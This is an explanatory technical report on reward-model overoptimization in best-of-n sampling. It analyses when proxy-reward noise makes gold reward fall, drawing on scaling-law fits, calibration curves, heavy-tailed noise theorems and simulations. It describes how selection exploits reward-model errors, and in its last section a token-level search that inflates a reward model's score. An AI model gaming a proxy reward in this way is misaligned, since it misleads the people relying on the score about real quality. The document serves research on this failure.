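# Random noise and systematic bias as causes of falling gold reward in best-of-n sampling

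## Best-of-n sampling, proxy reward and the observed fall in gold reward

Best-of-n sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model without changing it. A program sends the model the same prompt n times, scores each response, and returns the one with the highest score. The responses differ because the model picks its words partly at random. The method often works well. In *WebGPT* (2021), which describes a question-answering system that can use a web browser, human judges preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer 68% of the time.

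The scores usually come from a reward model, a second neural network that takes in a prompt and a response and outputs one number. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used what has become the usual recipe. They showed people two summaries of the same Reddit post, asked which was better, and gathered about 65,000 such comparisons. They then took a language model, added an output layer that produces a single number r, and trained it to make this quantity small, averaged over the comparisons:

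loss = −log σ( r(preferred) − r(rejected) )

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss shrinks as the preferred summary outscores the rejected one by a wider margin. The formula uses only differences between scores, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

People who run such a system want good responses, and they select them by the reward model's score, S, which is a proxy for how good a response is. The gold reward, V, is whatever an experiment treats as the truth. It may come from human judges, from checking whether an answer is correct, or from a larger reward model. The worry about relying on S is known as Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure when people turn it into a target.

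As n grows, the average proxy score of the selected response cannot fall, because adding draws never lowers the maximum, but its average gold reward can fall. The gold curve plots g(n), the expected gold reward of the selected response, against n. It starts at g(1), the average gold reward of a single random response. In a number of experiments, the gold curve has risen to a peak and then dropped while the proxy score kept rising. In this report, "decline" means a drop of this kind, from a peak at some n above 1. The term excludes curves that fall from n = 1 onwards, where selection is harmful from the start.

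Best-of-n sampling quickly reaches the extremes of the proxy's ranking as n grows. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, describe best-of-n as a search for the proxy's maximum and calculate that at n = 64 about half of the selected responses come from the top 1% of the ranking. A reward model can therefore rank typical pairs of responses well and still make best-of-n select poor responses if its errors are in that top 1%.

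Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI found an early example of a decline in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They used a 6-billion-parameter scorer to pick among solutions to school maths problems. Accuracy improved up to 400 solutions per problem and fell beyond that. Systematic measurements followed in 2022.

### The 2022 experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, wanted the whole gold curve, for many reward models, out to very large n. Human judgements on that scale cost too much, so they replaced the humans with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. Whatever this gold model scored higher counted as better, by definition. (How well a reward model can stand in for people is a separate doubt.)

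The proxies were smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. To train them, the researchers had a language model write pairs of responses to a broad range of instructions, then scored both responses with the gold model. They always marked the higher-scoring response as preferred, so the labels contained no randomness. They made 100,000 comparisons this way and held back a tenth for validation. They had also tried sampling the labels, but got noisier results.

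They then ran best-of-n against each proxy, mostly on a 1.2-billion-parameter language model, and in one experiment took n up to 60,000. To avoid drawing fresh responses for every value of n, they used an estimator from *WebGPT*. It sorts one large pool of N responses to a prompt by proxy score, then averages the gold reward of the highest-scoring response over every possible subset of size n. The response in position i from the bottom has the highest score in C(i − 1, n − 1) of the C(N, n) subsets, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The estimate is therefore an average of the pool's gold rewards, weighted by the fraction of subsets in which each response scores highest.

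Averaged over many prompts, gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Single prompts are much messier. Gao and colleagues print the answers that a 12-million-parameter proxy selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?":

| n | Selected answer, in brief | Proxy score | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled paragraph about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
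| 3 | A pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 and 10,000 | A bore hole in rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Best-of-10 selects the sponge, but best-of-100 replaces it with a tornado. The gold model also scores the pothole slightly above the sponge, so the right answer does not always get the highest gold reward. The clean rise and fall in gold reward appears only in the average, not in this one riddle.

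### The fitted curve

Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence rather than against n. The KL divergence here measures how far selection has moved the responses away from the model's ordinary output. It is the average, over selected responses, of the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under best-of-n to its probability under the unaided model.

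For best-of-n the calculation is short. Rank all possible responses to a prompt by proxy score, and let u, between 0 and 1, be a response's position in that ranking. A single random response is equally likely to land anywhere. The winner of n draws lies below position u only if all n draws do, which has probability uⁿ, so the winner's position has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the winner's average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹). Since the winner's average of log u is −1/n,

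KL = log n + (n − 1)(−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

with natural logarithms, in units called nats. Ten samples give 1.4 nats, a thousand give 5.9 and sixty thousand give 10. The quality of the reward model does not enter.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that the formula, which many papers state as an equality, is an upper bound. It gives too high a value when the same response appears more than once among the samples. For example, a model with two equally likely outputs can move at most log 2, about 0.69 nats, however large n becomes. The formula is accurate when n² times the probability of the most likely response is far below 1. Long free-text answers usually meet that condition, though it is harder to meet at n = 60,000.

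With d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that this curve fitted their best-of-n results:

R(d) = d(α − βd)

R is the gain in gold reward over the starting level, on a scale where the gold scores have variance 1. The coefficients α and β are positive and fitted to the data.

The stated reason for taking the square root is that KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. If gold reward were normally distributed and one could select on it directly, the winner's expected reward would grow roughly as √(2 log n). *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses this classical result as a ceiling on what any selection rule can achieve. Plotted against d, the ceiling is very nearly a straight line, with a slope of about 1.3 from n = 10 to n = 60,000. The αd term therefore has the shape of successful selection, presumably reduced because the proxy is imperfect, but the −βd²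 term still needs explaining.

Setting the slope α − 2βd to zero puts the peak at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but that expression is the peak's location. The curve returns to its starting level at d = α/β, which is twice the distance to the peak and therefore four times the KL divergence. The descent is long in terms of n. If a hypothetical reward model's curve peaked at n = 32, it would not return to its starting level until about n = 60,000, and at n = 1,000 it would still hold about 70% of its peak gain. An experimenter with a modest sampling budget could easily mistake such a curve for a plateau.

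The formula is an empirical fit. Gao and colleagues chose it by trying out forms on data up to n = 1,000. Only then did they run the experiment out to 60,000, and the formula correctly predicted the new results. They could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy score, which grows almost in proportion to d but curves slightly. The gold formula predicts an unlimited loss as d grows, so it must fail at some point if gold reward has a lower bound. They later interpreted α and β as reflecting different kinds of Goodhart effect, but the fit does not depend on that interpretation.

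Both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. β fell as the proxy grew, so the downward bend weakened, and larger reward models reached better gold scores overall. The size of the model that generates the responses had less effect. Replacing the 1.2-billion-parameter model with a 6-billion-parameter one reduced the gain from selection, since the larger model started from a higher gold score, but the peak stayed at almost the same KL divergence.

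More training data gave higher gold scores and a smaller fall, though α and β did not follow as clean a trend as they did with model size. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size barely beat chance. The gains came from having more distinct comparisons, since four passes through the same data did not change the gold score, while a single pass through four times as much data improved it substantially.

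Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, have since supplied the missing rule for how peak gold reward depends on the amount of training data, using newer and larger models. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters and their proxies have 0.6 to 4 billion, and they drew 8,192 responses for each test prompt. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the peak of each gold reward curve. The peak rose linearly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, so each equal increase in the peak requires multiplying the data by a larger factor than the one before.

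### Noise and bias in a fixed scorer

Two kinds of proxy error could explain the decline, and none of the above shows which is responsible. The error on a response is X = S − V, with S and V on the same scale. If X is random, then as n grows, the selected response is more and more often one whose score was raised by chance rather than by quality. If X is systematic, the reward model gives extra points for an identifiable feature, such as length, formatting or a confident tone, and selection favors responses with more of that feature at the expense of quality.

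The word "random" needs care because a trained reward model is a fixed function. It gives the same prompt and response the same score every time, so averaging repeated scores of one response removes no error. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) notes in its error analysis that the accuracy of its reward models on a fixed set of inputs has no run-to-run variance, and that chance enters its best-of-n results through the choice of candidates. The paper estimates this effect by generating 50 images per prompt and repeating the selection on 200 random subsets of each size.

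The language model samples a response at random, and that response determines both the gold reward V and the error X. Across many sampled responses, V and X can therefore vary together or separately, even though each is a fixed function of the text. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explicitly treats the noise in a reward model as a random variable over sampled responses, while pointing out that it is really a function that another model could learn.

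One of their examples shows how large such errors can be. The prompt asks for a winner at Wimbledon 2019. The reward model Skywork V1 gave Novak Djokovic −1.3, Hsieh Su-wei −8.2 and Robert Farah −19.3. All three won a title there that year, so their answers should get the same score, and the whole 18-point spread is error. Jack Sock, who won nothing there that year, got −18.8, slightly higher than Farah's score.

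Independent noise is error whose distribution is the same at every level of gold reward, so knowing how good a response is gives no information about how far the proxy misjudges it. Systematic bias is error that can be predicted from an identifiable feature of the response. For example, long answers to a prompt might have higher X on average than short answers to the same prompt. If the error is the same constant c for every response, so that S = V + c, the proxy ranks responses exactly as gold reward does, and *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that best-of-n then cannot produce a systematic decline in gold reward.

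The same error can be both systematic bias and independent noise. Suppose the Wimbledon scores turned out to rise with the player's fame. That would be a bias towards fame, but it would also qualify as independent noise if famous names made up the same share of right answers as of wrong ones, and fame raised the score by the same amount in both groups. Best-of-n depends only on the joint distribution of proxy score and gold reward over the sampled responses, whatever produced that distribution. Finding a feature that a reward model overrates therefore doesn't by itself explain a decline in gold reward.

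Gold reward can fall even when the training labels contain no noise. Human labels are noisy because people disagree about which response is better. In the summarisation project, Stiennon and colleagues agreed with one another on 73% of comparisons, and their hired labellers agreed with them on 77%. The labels in the 2022 experiment had no such disagreement, and the gold curves still fell. A proxy trained on perfectly consistent labels still makes errors, because it learns from a limited number of comparisons and a small network can represent only part of what a large one does.

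Aouad and colleagues tested label noise by drawing labels at random, with the odds favouring the better response, which made 33.6% of the labels differ from the noiseless version. The peak still rose with √(log M), though the fit was slightly looser. Random mistakes in labels partly cancel over a large dataset, unlike mistakes that all lean one way, which *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues a reward model is likely to absorb. Even then, selection depends on the bias in the finished scorer, whatever its source.

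Another kind of variation occurs between training runs. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings. The models gave widely varying scores to the same answer about who created Superman. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models that were about equally accurate on data like their training data. Their scores diverged on unfamiliar data, and more so when the underlying language models had started from different random seeds.

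Those comparisons hold the response fixed and vary the reward model, whereas best-of-n sampling holds the reward model fixed and varies the response. Errors can vary in one of these ways without varying in the other. If every training run yields a model that overrates long answers by the same amount, the models agree perfectly despite the bias. A quirk that appears in only one run counts as noise when runs are compared, yet it may be a consistent preference for some feature in the model used to select responses.

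The gold reward curve can take different shapes when the proxy is imperfect. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites theoretical work by Khalaf and colleagues in which the curve can improve steadily, rise and then fall, fall at once, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions.

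## Why independent, thin-tailed noise never lowers gold reward

Much of the random error one might expect in a reward model cannot make gold reward fall at any n. The proof uses the calibration curve, Q(u), which is the average gold reward of responses at position u in the proxy's ranking of responses to the same prompt. For example, Q(0.99) is the average gold reward of responses that outscore 99% of the others. Q is flat if proxy scores are unrelated to gold reward, and it rises all the way to u = 1 if higher-scoring responses have higher gold reward on average at every level.

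### From the ranking to the gold curve

The winner of n draws sits at position u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹, as in the KL calculation above. Once a response's position is given, whether it wins depends only on the other draws, which are independent of it. A winner at position u therefore has the same average gold reward, Q(u), as any other response there. Averaging over the winner's possible positions gives the gold curve:

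g(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du

At n = 1 the weight n·uⁿ⁻¹ equals 1 everywhere, so the integral equals the starting level. The formula assumes that no two responses tie. It also holds for a set of prompts if Q is averaged over them. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) used an equivalent formula in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* to find the n at which gold reward peaks.

The formula uses only ranks, not scores, so stretching or squeezing the proxy's scale doesn't change the result. The winner lands in the top 1/n of the ranking about 63% of the time and in the top 3/n about 95% of the time, so the result depends mostly on that part of the ranking. Gui and colleagues use this to bound how much the gold curves of two reward models can differ. If the models have the same calibration curve except in the top 0.1% of the ranking, and gold reward runs from 0 to 1, their gold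 curves can differ by at most 0.01 at n = 10, but by as much as 0.63 at n = 1,000.

The value of one more draw follows from the same reasoning. An extra response changes the result only if it beats the current winner. For the change to carry the selection past position u, the current winner must lie below u, which has probability uⁿ, and the new response must lie above it, which has probability 1 − u. Adding up the slope of Q over all positions, with those weights, gives

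g(n + 1) − g(n) = ∫₀¹ uⁿ(1 − u) Q′(u) du

The weight uⁿ(1 − u) is largest at u = n/(n + 1), which is again close to the top 1/n. Because the weight is never negative, an extra draw cannot lower expected gold reward if Q never falls.

### Why a decline needs a downturn in the calibration curve

Suppose instead that Q rises up to some position u* and falls beyond it. One more draw then brings a gain from the rising part and a loss from the falling part. Going from n to n + 1 multiplies the contribution from each position u by u. Contributions to the gain are multiplied by at most u*, and contributions to the loss by more than u*, so the loss grows relative to the gain. Once the loss is larger, it stays larger. The gold curve therefore has at most one peak, and the first n at which another draw no longer helps is the best n.

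Gui and colleagues prove more generally that the gold curve cannot have more turning points than the calibration curve Q, so best-of-n can smooth away a turn but not create one. They prove the same for curves estimated from a single pool of responses, the method that Gao and colleagues took from *WebGPT*. If such an estimate shows a decline, the pool's average gold reward must also fall somewhere as proxy rank rises.

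An invented curve makes this concrete. Let Q(u) = u − ½u²⁰, which rises until u is about 0.89 and then drops to ½ at the top. The winner's average of uᵏ is n/(n + k), so

g(n) = n/(n + 1) − ½·n/(n + 20)

Gold reward starts at 0.48, peaks at 0.75 when n = 8, and falls to 0.57 at n = 100 and 0.51 at n = 1,000. The weight uⁿ(1 − u) implies, as a rule of thumb, that a turn at position u* matters most near n = u*/(1 − u*), which is 7.8 here.

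Khalaf and colleagues built a similar case from real text. A small language model wrote 60,000 responses to one summarisation prompt, and a reward model scored them. The researchers set the proxy equal to the gold reward except in a top slice of the ranking, where they made gold reward fall as the proxy score rose. Under best-of-n, gold reward then showed the familiar rise and fall as n increased. When only the top 5% was reversed, a softer selection rule, which sometimes picks a lower-scoring response, achieved 10% higher expected gold reward than best-of-n from about n = 50.

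A theorem in the same paper is too strong as stated. According to the theorem, the gold curve has at most one turning point for any bounded, non-negative gold reward. Adding ½u¹⁰⁰⁰ to the invented curve above gives a counterexample. The new term raises Q noticeably only when u is very close to 1, and gold reward now peaks at 0.75 when n = 8, falls to 0.62 at n = 100, and rises back to 0.76 at n = 1,000. The gold curve is guaranteed to have a single peak only if Q has a single peak.

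So noise can cause a decline only if Q decreases over some range of scores, meaning that a higher score in that range goes with lower average quality.

### Normally distributed noise

Take the simplest model, S = V + X, where the error X is independent of the gold reward V and both follow normal distributions with mean zero. We want E[V | S = s], the average gold reward of responses that score s. Define

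b = Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

and look at the leftover V − bS, which equals (1 − b)V − bX. Its covariance with S is (1 − b)Var(V) − b·Var(X), and putting in the value of b makes this zero. For jointly normal variables zero covariance means independence, so knowing S tells us nothing about the leftover, whose average stays at zero. Hence

E[V | S = s] = b·s

This is a straight line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1. A response that scores 4 when b = ½ has an expected gold reward of 2, and on average the other 2 points are noise. The line never falls, so Q never falls either, and g(n) rises at every n.

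Suppose both variances equal 1. The proxy score then has variance 2, and b is ½. The winner's average proxy score is √2 times the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, and its average gold reward is half its average proxy score. Cook, on a mathematics blog, gives the expected maximum as n∫x·Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹φ(x)dx, where φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution. This is the formula for g(n) when the proxy equals gold reward exactly.

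| n | √KL | Proxy score of winner | Gold reward of winner | Gold reward if selecting on V itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The gap between proxy score and gold reward grows from 1.09 to 2.29 over this range, but the responses keep getting better. The same is true of noisier proxies. With Var(X) = 9, the winner at n = 1,000 has a proxy score of 10.3 and a gold reward of only 1.0, but that is still twice the gold reward of the winner at n = 10.

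Gold reward rises more slowly as n grows, with or without this kind of noise, because extreme draws from a normal distribution are rare. With the noise, going from 10 draws to 100 adds 0.68, and the next 900 draws add only 0.52. The noise multiplies gold reward at every n by the same factor, √b, or 0.71 here, so it doesn't cause the flattening that people often attribute to it. It does increase the number of draws needed to reach a given gold reward. Selecting on V itself would reach 2.29 with fewer than 60 draws instead of 1,000.

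Gold reward rises almost linearly with √KL, as it does with perfect selection, but less steeply. Gold reward divided by √KL is 0.92, 0.93 and 0.94 in the three rows. In both cases, gold reward has no upper limit unless its scale is bounded, as with the fraction of correct answers.

A straight line in √KL is also about the best possible shape. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) proves that if the reward's tails under the original model are no heavier than a normal distribution's, no method of selection or training can make average reward grow faster than in proportion to √KL. With heavier, exponential tails, the limit is looser and grows in proportion to KL itself. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) replaces these upper bounds with an exact expression for the best possible policy under a KL penalty, and finds that the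 gain depends on the KL divergence in both directions between the original model and the new one.

Independent normal noise reduces α in the fitted curve R(d) = d(α − βd) and leaves β at about zero. It can explain why a reward model helps less than it should, but it doesn't bend the curve downward.

### Log-concave noise

This holds for any noise whose probability density is log-concave, meaning that the graph of its logarithm never bends upwards. *Log-Concavity and Strong Log-Concavity*, a review by Saumard and Wellner (2014), includes the normal, logistic, Laplace and uniform distributions among its examples. A log-concave density has a single hump, and its tails shrink at least exponentially fast, so all log-concave noise is thin-tailed.

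If the noise is independent of gold reward and log-concave, the gold curve never falls, whatever the distribution of gold reward. To see why, take two levels of gold reward, a low one a and a high one b, and suppose a response has proxy score s. Either its gold reward is b and its error is s − b, or its gold reward is a and its error is s − a, which is larger. With p for the density of the noise, the logarithm of the odds in favour of b is

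log odds = constant + log p(s − b) − log p(s − a)

where the constant reflects how common each level is to begin with. Now raise s a little. Both errors grow by the same amount. Because log p never bends upwards, its slope at the larger error, s − a, is no higher than its slope at the smaller error, s − b. So the difference between the two terms cannot shrink, and the odds in favour of the better response stay the same or improve. This holds for every pair of levels, which means that average gold reward cannot fall as the score rises. Q therefore never turns down.

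For normal noise and any distribution of gold reward, Gui and colleagues show that the slope of E[V | S = s] equals the variance of V among responses with score s, divided by the variance of the noise. In the worked example, these variances are ½ and 1, so the slope is ½, as before. Expected gold reward rises with the score as long as responses with the same score differ in gold reward.

Bradley Efron proved a version of this result in 1965. He showed that if two independent, log-concave quantities have a known sum, the average of anything that increases with both of them cannot fall as the sum rises. Saumard and Wellner give a short proof. Unlike the argument above, Efron's theorem requires gold reward to be log-concave too, but it also shows that average error among responses with score s cannot fall as s rises. The widening gap in the table is therefore typical, because under these conditions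 extra selection never reduces the average error in the winner's score or the winner's average gold reward.

### A true plateau

Log-concave noise cannot make gold reward fall, but gold reward may stop rising. Laplace noise, whose density is proportional to e^(−|x|/c) for some scale c, is only just log-concave, because the logarithm of its density falls in a straight line on either side of zero. Above zero, the two terms in the odds argument therefore change by equal amounts, and the odds stop changing.

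Suppose gold reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, half of all answers are correct, and c = 1. For any score above 1, the error is positive whether the answer is correct or wrong, and the noise density is e times higher at the smaller error, which belongs to the correct answer. The odds that the answer is correct are therefore e to 1, a probability of about 73%, whether the score is 2 or 20. As n grows, the accuracy of the winning answer rises from 50% towards 73%. It is already close at n = 10, because only winners scoring below 1 have a different accuracy, and the chance that all ten draws score below 1 is about 1.5%.

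With normal noise of the same variance, by contrast, the higher the score, the stronger the evidence that the answer is correct. Accuracy is a little over 90% at n = 1,000 and continues to rise very slowly toward 100% as n increases.

In general, the plateau for Laplace noise and bounded gold reward is the average of V after reweighting each response by e^(V/c):

plateau = E[V·e^(V/c)] / E[e^(V/c)]

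This can happen even when gold reward is unbounded. If V is normal with variance 1, the same formula gives a ceiling of 1/c. Laplace noise with variance 1 has c = 0.71, so gold reward can never pass 1.41. In the table above, normal noise with the same variance, and so the same correlation between proxy and gold, took gold reward to 1.77 at n = 100 and 2.29 at n = 1,000. One therefore can't distinguish the two cases by measuring this correlation, however accurately.

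Gui and colleagues checked the predictions by simulation. They drew gold reward from a uniform distribution and added noise at six levels, so that the correlation between proxy and gold ranged from 0.5 to 0.95, and they simulated 20,000 sets of up to 512 candidates at each level. With normal noise, measured gold reward was highest at n = 512 in all six cases. With Laplace noise, it was highest at 512 in one case and at a smaller n in the other five, but the drop after the maximum was never statistically distinguishable from zero. Since Laplace noise is log-concave, the true curve cannot peak at those smaller values of n, and the apparent peaks are sampling error on a flat part of the curve. Sampling error can also produce apparent peaks with real reward models, so a small drop after the highest measured point on a plateau is weak evidence of a decline.

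### Thin tails are not quite enough

The exact condition for independent noise never to lower gold reward is log-concavity. The usual summary gives the condition as thin tails, which is nearly right, but some thin-tailed noise is not log-concave. Gui and colleagues prove that for any independent noise with a smooth density that is not log-concave, there are two levels of gold reward, and a mix of them, for which Q falls somewhere.

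For example, let V be normal with variance 1, and suppose the reward model adds a 10-point bonus to 1% of responses, chosen independently of quality. This error takes only two values, so its tails are very thin. Up to about n = 25, the sample usually contains no response with a bonus, so selection depends on quality alone and gold reward rises to about 1.5. Around n = 200, the sample typically contains one, two or three responses with a bonus. The selected response is the best of only those few, and average gold reward falls to about 0.8. At n = 1,000, it is the best of about ten, and gold reward is back to 1.5. By n = 10,000, gold reward has reached 2.5.

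The decline is real, and an experiment that stopped at n = 200 would show the familiar rise and fall. Thin tails guarantee only that the decline is temporary. Errors have a largest possible value, and once the sample contains many responses with that error, selection again picks among them by quality. The example depends on a gap in the noise distribution, with nothing between a small error and a very large one. Noise from many small, unrelated mistakes is close to normally distributed, so it has no such gap.

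Gao and colleagues derived the straight-line formula for normal gold reward with normal noise, and an approximate version for noise confined to a very narrow range. Under either assumption, gold reward has to rise with the proxy score. In their experiment it fell, so they concluded that there must be "noise distributions violating these assumptions or other kinds of Goodhart at play".

The later results narrow the first of those options. Replacing normal noise with logistic, Laplace or wide uniform noise violates the assumptions, but gold reward still doesn't decline as long as the noise is independent of it. Noise can explain a falling gold curve only under more specific conditions, such as when the error has heavy tails or varies more among bad responses than among good ones.

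## Noise that can lower gold reward: heavy tails and scatter that depends on quality

Independent noise can cause a lasting decline in gold reward if very large errors are common enough. With normal noise, a very large error is so improbable that an extreme score is good evidence of real quality. With heavy-tailed noise, the probability of an error shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the error grows, so an error of 10 may be only slightly rarer than an error of 9. An extreme score is then probably due to a large positive error, whatever the response's quality.

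The Student-t distribution is the standard example. It is bell-shaped like the normal, but its tails shrink as a power of the error. A number ν, the degrees of freedom, sets how fast, and a lower ν means heavier tails. With ν = 3 the density is proportional to 1/(3 + x²)². Take the earlier case in which gold reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and half of all answers are correct. The odds that an answer with score s is correct are

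odds = [ (3 + s²) / (3 + (s − 1)²) ]²

At a score of 2.3 the answer has a 76% chance of being correct, which is the highest this formula gives. The chance is 68% at a score of 5, 60% at 10 and 51% at 100. The calibration curve therefore turns down, and the gold curve follows it:

| n | 1 | 11 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of selected answer | 50% | 73% | 66% | 58% | 54% |

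Gui and colleagues calculate that gold reward peaks at n = 11 in this case. With ν = 1 it peaks at n = 5, and with ν = 5 at n = 22 to 24. Tripling the size of the noise barely moves these peaks, so once the noise is large, the shape of the tail determines the n at which gold reward peaks, and the size of the noise mainly affects the height of the peak.

### What happens in the limit

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved two general theorems about S = V + X with independent noise. They model selection as keeping every response that scores above a threshold t, then raising t. Their results carry over to best-of-n because, if the second-highest of n draws scores t, we know only that the winner scored above t. The winner's average gold reward is then E[V | S > t], the average over all responses above that threshold. The gold curve g(n) is this quantity averaged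 over the distribution of the second-highest score, which shifts upward as n grows.

Their Theorem 5 covers heavy tails and has three conditions:

- V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential, a slightly stronger property than being heavy-tailed. When the sum of two independent errors is extreme, one of them alone is almost always responsible. Formally, P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X > x) tends to 2.
- The tail of V is lighter than the tail of X by more than a factor of t. For some p > 1, tᵖ · P(V > t) / P(X > t) tends to 0.

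Under these conditions E[V | S > t] tends to E[V] as t rises, so extreme selection does no better on average than picking a response at random. A response of quality v needs an error above t − v to pass the threshold. When the tail is very flat, the probability of such an error is almost the same for every ordinary value of v, so the responses that pass have nearly the same mix of qualities as responses in general. Exceptionally good responses could pass with a small error, but they are too rare to affect the average.

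Theorem 6 covers thin tails, where P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) tends to 0 as t grows, so an error that exceeds t becomes arbitrarily unlikely to exceed t + 1. If V also has a finite mean and no upper limit, E[V | S > t] grows without bound. For any quality level c, a response worse than c needs an error at least one unit larger to pass the threshold than a response better than c + 1 does, and at high thresholds the larger error is far less likely. Normal noise meets the condition. Laplace noise doesn't, because the ratio stays at e^(−1/b) for noise of scale b. The theorem concerns only the limit, so normal noise plus a large bonus on 1% of responses meets its condition but can still produce a temporary decline like the one described earlier.

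Gui and colleagues cover all three cases in one theorem for gold reward with an upper limit, such as correctness. The result depends on how steeply the logarithm of the noise density falls at very large errors, a limiting slope they call λ.

| Independent noise | λ | Average gold reward at the top of the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | infinite | the highest possible value |
| Laplace, scale c | 1/c | a plateau between the starting level and the highest value |
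| Student-t | 0 | the starting level |

When answers are either correct or wrong, λ is the amount by which an extreme score raises the log odds that an answer is correct. If λ is zero and some n gives a better result than a single random response, gold reward must peak at a finite n.

Gold reward returns slowly to its starting level. For Student-t noise, the remaining gain shrinks roughly as n^(−1/ν), so with ν = 3, halving it takes about ten times as many draws, as the accuracy figures above show. With ν = 30, the decline exists in theory, but nobody could sample enough responses to see it.

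Gui and colleagues show that even if only a small fraction π of responses get heavy-tailed errors and the rest get normal ones, gold reward still ends at its starting level as n grows. At a given n, the heavy-tailed errors can change gold reward by at most nπ times the range of possible gold rewards. If they affect one response in 100,000, the change at n = 100 is at most 0.1% of that range. Gold reward can therefore rise all the way to the largest n tested and still fall at larger n.

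### Simulated declines

The simulations of normal and Laplace noise described earlier are among 162 that Gui and colleagues ran, with n up to 512. The full set covers nine kinds of error at the same six levels of correlation. The earlier simulations used uniformly distributed gold reward, and the full set also includes normally distributed and binary (correct or wrong) gold reward. The researchers counted a decline only when the drop from the peak to n = 512 was statistically significant.

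With uniform gold reward, Student-t noise with ν of 2.5, 3, 4 or 6 made gold reward decline at all six correlations. Results were mixed at ν = 10, and at ν = 30 gold reward was still rising at n = 512. Gold reward declined in 28 of 54 simulations when it was correct-or-wrong, compared with 24 when it was uniform and 17 when it was normal. With normal gold reward, excellent responses occasionally score high enough to compete with responses with lucky noise, which postpones the decline.

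A better proxy delayed and reduced the drop in gold reward but did not prevent it. For ν = 2.5, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from n = 12 to n = 32 and reduced the later drop from 0.50 to 0.30 (gold reward has a standard deviation of 1). The drop remained even though a correlation of 0.95 would be excellent for a reward model. For ν = 6 at the same correlation, the peak was at n = 128 and the drop was only 0.02.

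Kwa and colleagues tested values of n up to 65,536, with noise whose standard deviation was half that of gold reward. With normal noise, gold reward rose steadily with n. In five of six combinations with Student-t or lognormal noise, gold reward peaked at an n between about 100 and 1,000 and then fell. They also tried Lévy noise, whose tails are so heavy that its variance is infinite, and selection gave no clear improvement at any n.

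### A floor at the starting level

In all of these cases gold reward falls back towards the starting level and stops there. That is a general limit on independent noise, whatever its tails. A response of quality v passes a threshold t with probability P(X > t − v), and this probability can only rise with v. Better responses are therefore at least as likely to pass as worse ones, which gives

E[V | S > t] ≥ E[V]

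for every threshold. Since g(n) is an average of the left-hand side over the runner-up's score, g(n) can never be lower than g(1).

This gives a test. If selection makes responses worse than random ones by more than sampling error, independent additive noise cannot be the explanation. Nor can it explain a gold reward curve that falls from the start, or a top slice of the ranking whose average gold reward is below the overall average, both of which Gui and colleagues found in a few real candidate pools. The test still works if the noise has a different distribution for each prompt, because the inequality holds for every prompt and so holds on average. It also works if the scale of either reward is stretched, as long as the order of the responses on that scale stays the same.

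However, the slice must include every response above its cutoff. In the earlier example, where 1% of responses get a 10-point bonus, nearly all responses scoring about 7 are poor ones with a bonus, and their average gold reward is about −3. The average gold reward of all responses scoring above 7 is still no lower than the overall average of zero.

Passing the test is only weak evidence of heavy-tailed independent noise, because several other kinds of error would also make the gold curve peak and then fall halfway back to its starting level.

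### The tails of real reward scores

Whether heavy tails explain real declines depends on the errors that reward models make. Kwa and colleagues looked for evidence in the scores of two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 strings of random tokens. They also had the chat model Llama 2 7B write 16,000 short texts, each starting from five random tokens, and scored those with Starling.

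On the texts written by Llama, Starling's scores were roughly normal, with a longer tail on the low side. The smaller model's scores on random tokens were also close to normal. Starling's scores on random tokens had heavier tails than a normal distribution and included an outlier, but they were still compatible with thin tails. Random tokens matter less for best-of-n because language models seldom write them.

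Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also ran a search that edits a text token by token to raise its Starling score. The highest-scoring text it found reached 2.2, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's ordinary output. Llama's probability of generating that text was about e^(−1340), so best-of-n would never produce it.

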